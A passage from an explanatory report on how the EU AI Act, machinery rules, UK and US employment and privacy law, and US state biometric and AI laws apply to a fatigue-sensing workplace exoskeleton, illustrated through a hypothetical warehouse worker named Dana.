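The AI Act also has a high-risk category for worker management. It covers AI meant to make decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. Whether Dana's exoskeleton falls into this category depends mostly on how the fatigue estimate is used.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "decision" broadly. A system can still count even if a manager makes the final choice, provided the manager relies on it heavily. The terms of work include pay, working time and rest periods. Small operational choices, such as moving a lunch break within a shift without shortening it, do not count.

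An exoskeleton that only adjusts its own motors therefore seems to fall outside the category. The software would probably qualify if it sent Dana home early without pay, or gave her supervisor a score to use in setting her hours.

It is less clear whether allocating tasks by fatigue is high-risk, because being tired on a given afternoon is a passing state and not obviously a personal trait. But the sawing arm stores a fatigue capacity for each person, which looks much more like a trait. The system in the plastics factory suggested new tasks based partly on workers' body signals and their answers about pain. It would be a strong candidate for the high-risk category, even though workers approved each change.

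Two examples in the European Commission's *Employment*, a guidance page on the AI Act, are useful comparisons, though none of the page's examples involves a wearable or a fatigue estimate. Software that scores lawyers on speed and responsiveness, then uses the score to assign cases, is high-risk. An app that suggests busy areas to delivery couriers is not, because they can ignore its suggestions without penalty and the company doesn't record who does. By the same reasoning, Dana's exoskeleton could probably suggest a break without becoming high-risk, provided the warehouse neither logged nor punished her refusals.

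The Act exempts some minor tools from the high-risk category, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But a system that profiles people can't use this exemption (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, and a running fatigue score for Dana would very likely count as profiling.

Some fatigue-adaptive machines may not legally be AI at all. The Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, which is a fair description of the sawing arm's equations. A neural network trained on examples would count as AI, even if it gave Dana exactly the same support. The way engineers compute the estimate can therefore matter as much to the AI Act as what the machine does with it:

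| Version of the exoskeleton | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Fixed equations adjust the motors | May not count as AI |
| A trained model adjusts the motors, and the estimate stays inside | AI, but not worker management |
| A trained model gives a supervisor scores for setting hours or pay | High-risk worker management |
| A trained model infers anger or dissatisfaction from heartbeats | Banned at work, unless strictly for medical or safety reasons |

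Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, but will not need their consent.

### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules for worker management from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force less than a week before the original date. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The ban on emotion recognition at work remains in force, and the amendments do not weaken the GDPR's rules on employee consent.

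Models already on the market get a further exemption. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An exoskeleton launched in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2032. A manufacturer might hesitate to replace a poor fatigue estimate with a better one, because a significant design change would end the exemption. High-risk systems used by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

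The amendments also allow manufacturers and employers to use sensitive data to check AI for bias, where this is strictly necessary and under strict conditions. For example, a manufacturer could test whether its fatigue estimate was less accurate for workers with a particular health condition. The new permission does not itself require anyone to run such a test.

### Machinery rules

A motorised exoskeleton is also a machine. As of December 2026, the EU's Machinery Directive still applies, but the Machinery Regulation is due to replace it on 20 January 2027. Under the 2026 amendments, most of the safety requirements for high-risk AI in machines will come through this regulation instead of directly from the AI Act. The Commission must add them by 2 August 2028, and they must reflect the AI Act's requirements for manufacturers, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The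 requirements to be carried over do not include the employer's duty to inform workers, so that duty will probably apply only if the exoskeleton also counts as a system for managing workers.

AI can fall under these rules as a "safety component", a term the amendments narrowed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that software used solely for assistance, performance or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer that sells an exoskeleton to prevent injuries is therefore more likely to face the stricter rules than one that sells it for comfort. But calling the device a comfort aid wouldn't exempt the manufacturer if a software fault could remove the support while Dana was halfway through a lift.

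The classification also depends on whether the machine needs an outside assessment before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires one for certain machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour using machine learning. A manufacturer using fixed equations would be less likely to need one.

### The UK and the Serco case

The UK kept most of the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view of consent in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers. Because employers have power over workers, they usually can't rely on consent unless the workers have a real choice. The ICO says employers should identify another legal ground, use the least intrusive method that works, and assess the risks before they start.

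The ICO enforced these principles against Serco Leisure in February 2024. The company and related trusts had used facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The ICO found that they had not shown this was necessary when identity cards or fobs could record attendance too, and that staff had no clear way to opt out. It ordered them to stop and destroy the biometric data they had no legal duty to keep.

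Serco used the data to identify people, not to estimate fatigue, and a body sensor that prevented injuries would be easier to justify than a time clock. But Dana's employer would face much the same questions, and would have to explain why a dial or a hip sensor wasn't good enough and what happened to workers who refused.

### When a wearable is a medical examination in the US

The main federal limit in the US is the Americans with Disabilities Act's (ADA) restriction on medical examinations by employers, which protects all employees, whether or not they have a disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA, applied the law to body sensors in a December 2024 fact sheet, *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws*.

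The fact sheet lists exoskeletons as wearables, but physical support alone is not a medical examination. An employer may be conducting one if it uses a wearable's sensors to collect information about someone's physical condition. The agency gives blood pressure monitors and eye trackers as examples, and its press release, EEOC (2024), also mentions heart rate and fatigue.

Older EEOC guidance, from 2000, gives a more detailed test. One factor is whether the employer measures how well someone does a task or how their body responds to it. Counting Dana's boxes measures her performance, but recording her heart rate and muscle activity while she lifts them measures her body's response, which makes it more likely to count as a medical examination. The employer could reply that no doctor interprets the readings and that their purpose is to set a motor, not to find an illness. This argument would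 be stronger if the device discarded the readings immediately, and much weaker if it reported irregular heartbeats.

If the sensors amount to a medical examination, the warehouse can generally require them only if they are "job-related and consistent with business necessity". In the EEOC's view, the employer usually must have a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence about a particular person, that a medical condition prevents that person from doing essential parts of the job or makes them a serious safety risk that a reasonable adjustment can't remove. A general wish to reduce back injuries would not be enough to justify examining Dana.

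Courts have sometimes been more flexible. In *Conroy v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (2003), a federal appeals court accepted that an employer could make a medical inquiry of a defined group of workers if it showed that the inquiry served a vital need and was no broader than necessary. Dana's employer might argue that everyone who lifts heavy boxes forms such a group, but it would still need evidence that measuring their fatigue was necessary.

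The fact sheet describes three other situations in which the ADA allows medical examinations:

- A federal safety law or regulation requires them.
- The employee has a public-safety job, such as police officer or firefighter, though this applies only to certain positions.
- They are a voluntary part of a health programme reasonably designed to promote health or prevent disease.

Consent matters in the last of these. In the EEOC's example, an employer orders a worker called Marco to wear a watch that records his vital signs and gait. Because he has no choice, the watch does not qualify as part of a voluntary programme. Dana's compulsory exoskeleton would fail for the same reason. An optional one might qualify, but a bonus for wearing it would make that less certain. A federal court threw out the EEOC's earlier limits on rewards for joining health programmes, so employers have no clear figure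 for how large a reward can be.

### Confidentiality and later decisions

Even when an examination is lawful, the employer must keep the results confidential and store them separately from personnel files. The ADA lets supervisors learn about necessary restrictions on a person's work, but not browse their medical data. The warehouse could tell a supervisor that Dana shouldn't lift more than 15 kilograms, but a live display of her heart rate would be much harder to justify.

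The fact sheet also warns against using readings to discriminate. An employer would risk breaking the law if it used heart rate, temperature or fatigue to guess that a worker was pregnant and then put her on unpaid leave against her will. Dana may be entitled to an exception because of pregnancy, disability or religion, even if the warehouse can lawfully require the device for everyone else.

### Does the fact sheet still stand?

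The EEOC removed the fact sheet from its website within about two months. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists it among several documents that disappeared after the administration changed in January 2025. There is no clear record that the EEOC formally rescinded it, but an employer can't safely treat it as the agency's current position. The EEOC's main AI pages were still missing in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026), which does not mention the wearables fact sheet.

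The ADA has not changed. The fact sheet only explained existing duties, so a worker like Dana could still challenge a compulsory chest strap. But she would have less official guidance to support her, and the EEOC might be less interested in pursuing the case. National Law Review reports that AI was not among the enforcement priorities the agency's chair had announced, although the agency's formal plan through 2028 still listed it.

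Other agencies have also withdrawn guidance. GAO reports that in February 2025 the National Labor Relations Board's acting general counsel rescinded a memo warning that surveillance could interfere with workers' right to organise. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rescinded guidance that applied credit-reporting law to surveillance-based scores from outside companies. That guidance called for workers' consent and a way to dispute mistakes, so it might have helped Dana if the exoskeleton's manufacturer had sold fatigue scores to employers. The law remains, but without the guidance it is less clear how it applies to such scores.

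### State laws

Many state biometric laws would not cover Dana's readings because they focus on data used to identify people. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eyes, hands or face. It would cover her fingerprint if she used it to log in to the exoskeleton, but probably not her EMG or heart rate. Texas's law has a similar list.

The Illinois law also treats consent differently from the GDPR. An employer needs a written release before collecting a fingerprint, but the law expressly allows employers to make signing a condition of employment. Dana would know what she was agreeing to, but she could lose the job if she refused.

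Colorado is in between. The state passed a law in 2024 requiring employee consent for biometric data, according to Littler's *EEOC Fact Sheet on Wearable Technologies Indicates Growing Concern over Employee Monitoring*. Employers can require that consent only for certain purposes, including workplace safety. The law covers data that can identify someone, so whether it applied to Dana's exoskeleton could depend on whether her heartbeat pattern was distinctive enough. If it did apply, her employer might be able to require her consent on safety grounds, though a European regulator would reject that consent.

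Other states, including New York, Connecticut and Delaware, require employers to give written notice of many kinds of monitoring, according to Littler. New York's law covers phone calls, email and internet use, so it probably would not apply to muscle signals. Connecticut's is broader and includes information about employees' activities on the employer's premises. A notice would tell Dana about the sensors but would not give her a right to refuse them.

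State AI laws matter more once the fatigue estimate affects someone's job. For example, a manager might cut older workers' hours because the software gives them higher fatigue estimates. This could happen if engineers trained it on ratings like those in the wrist experiment. According to the National Law Review, rules in force in California since October 2025 and in Illinois since January 2026 can cover discriminatory effects, even if unintended. Texas's 2026 law requires intent, although federal age-discrimination law would still apply there. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI but postponed it to 30 June 2026.

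### What consent can authorise

These laws differ most in what they let an employer do with a worker's signature:

| Law | What consent can do | What the employer can rely on without it |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Rarely justifies monitoring, unless refusing has no bad consequences | A necessary purpose and, for health data, a specific exception |
| UK data protection law | Much the same | Much the same |
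| EU ban on emotion recognition at work | Nothing | A strictly medical or safety purpose |
| US Americans with Disabilities Act | Permits medical examinations in a voluntary health programme | Business necessity, a federal safety rule or certain public-safety jobs |
| Illinois biometric law | Permits collection, even if signing is a condition of the job | Little, for the identifiers it covers |
| Colorado biometric law | Permits collection, and the employer can require it for safety | Little, for the identifiers it covers |

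The European approach protects Dana better from being pressured to sign, but it can also frustrate a worker who wants the device. If the warehouse can't show that it needs her heart rate, her willingness to share it may not be enough. The Illinois approach respects the choice of a worker who wants the device, but it offers little protection beyond a warning to one who doesn't.

### What the laws leave open about the machine

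Privacy and disability law mostly govern what the warehouse can learn about Dana and how it uses that information. They apply much less to how the motors respond to her.

The EU's machinery rules come closest to regulating this behaviour. They require manufacturers to reduce physical strain and to avoid making people work at a pace set by the machine. The new regulation also requires machines that learn to be designed to communicate their planned actions to operators where relevant, which could mean a signal before the support changes. The regulation does not give Dana a general right to refuse the change.

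The AI Act's high-risk rules require appropriate accuracy but set no maximum error for a fatigue estimate. In the earlier example, a robot stepped in for 17% of people who were still fresh, and a manufacturer could call that rate acceptable for a device that adds gentle support. The Act's human oversight rules also let the employer choose who oversees the system, which could be a supervisor instead of the person wearing it.

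No law discussed here sets the trigger level, determines how much strain is acceptable for a given output, or requires adaptive help to work better than a dial. The rules on health data don't apply to an exoskeleton that collects none, so the warehouse could remove the electrodes and chest strap, run the motors on a fixed schedule, and still order Dana to wear it. She would then have to rely on safety law, a union or works council, or her employer's willingness to listen.
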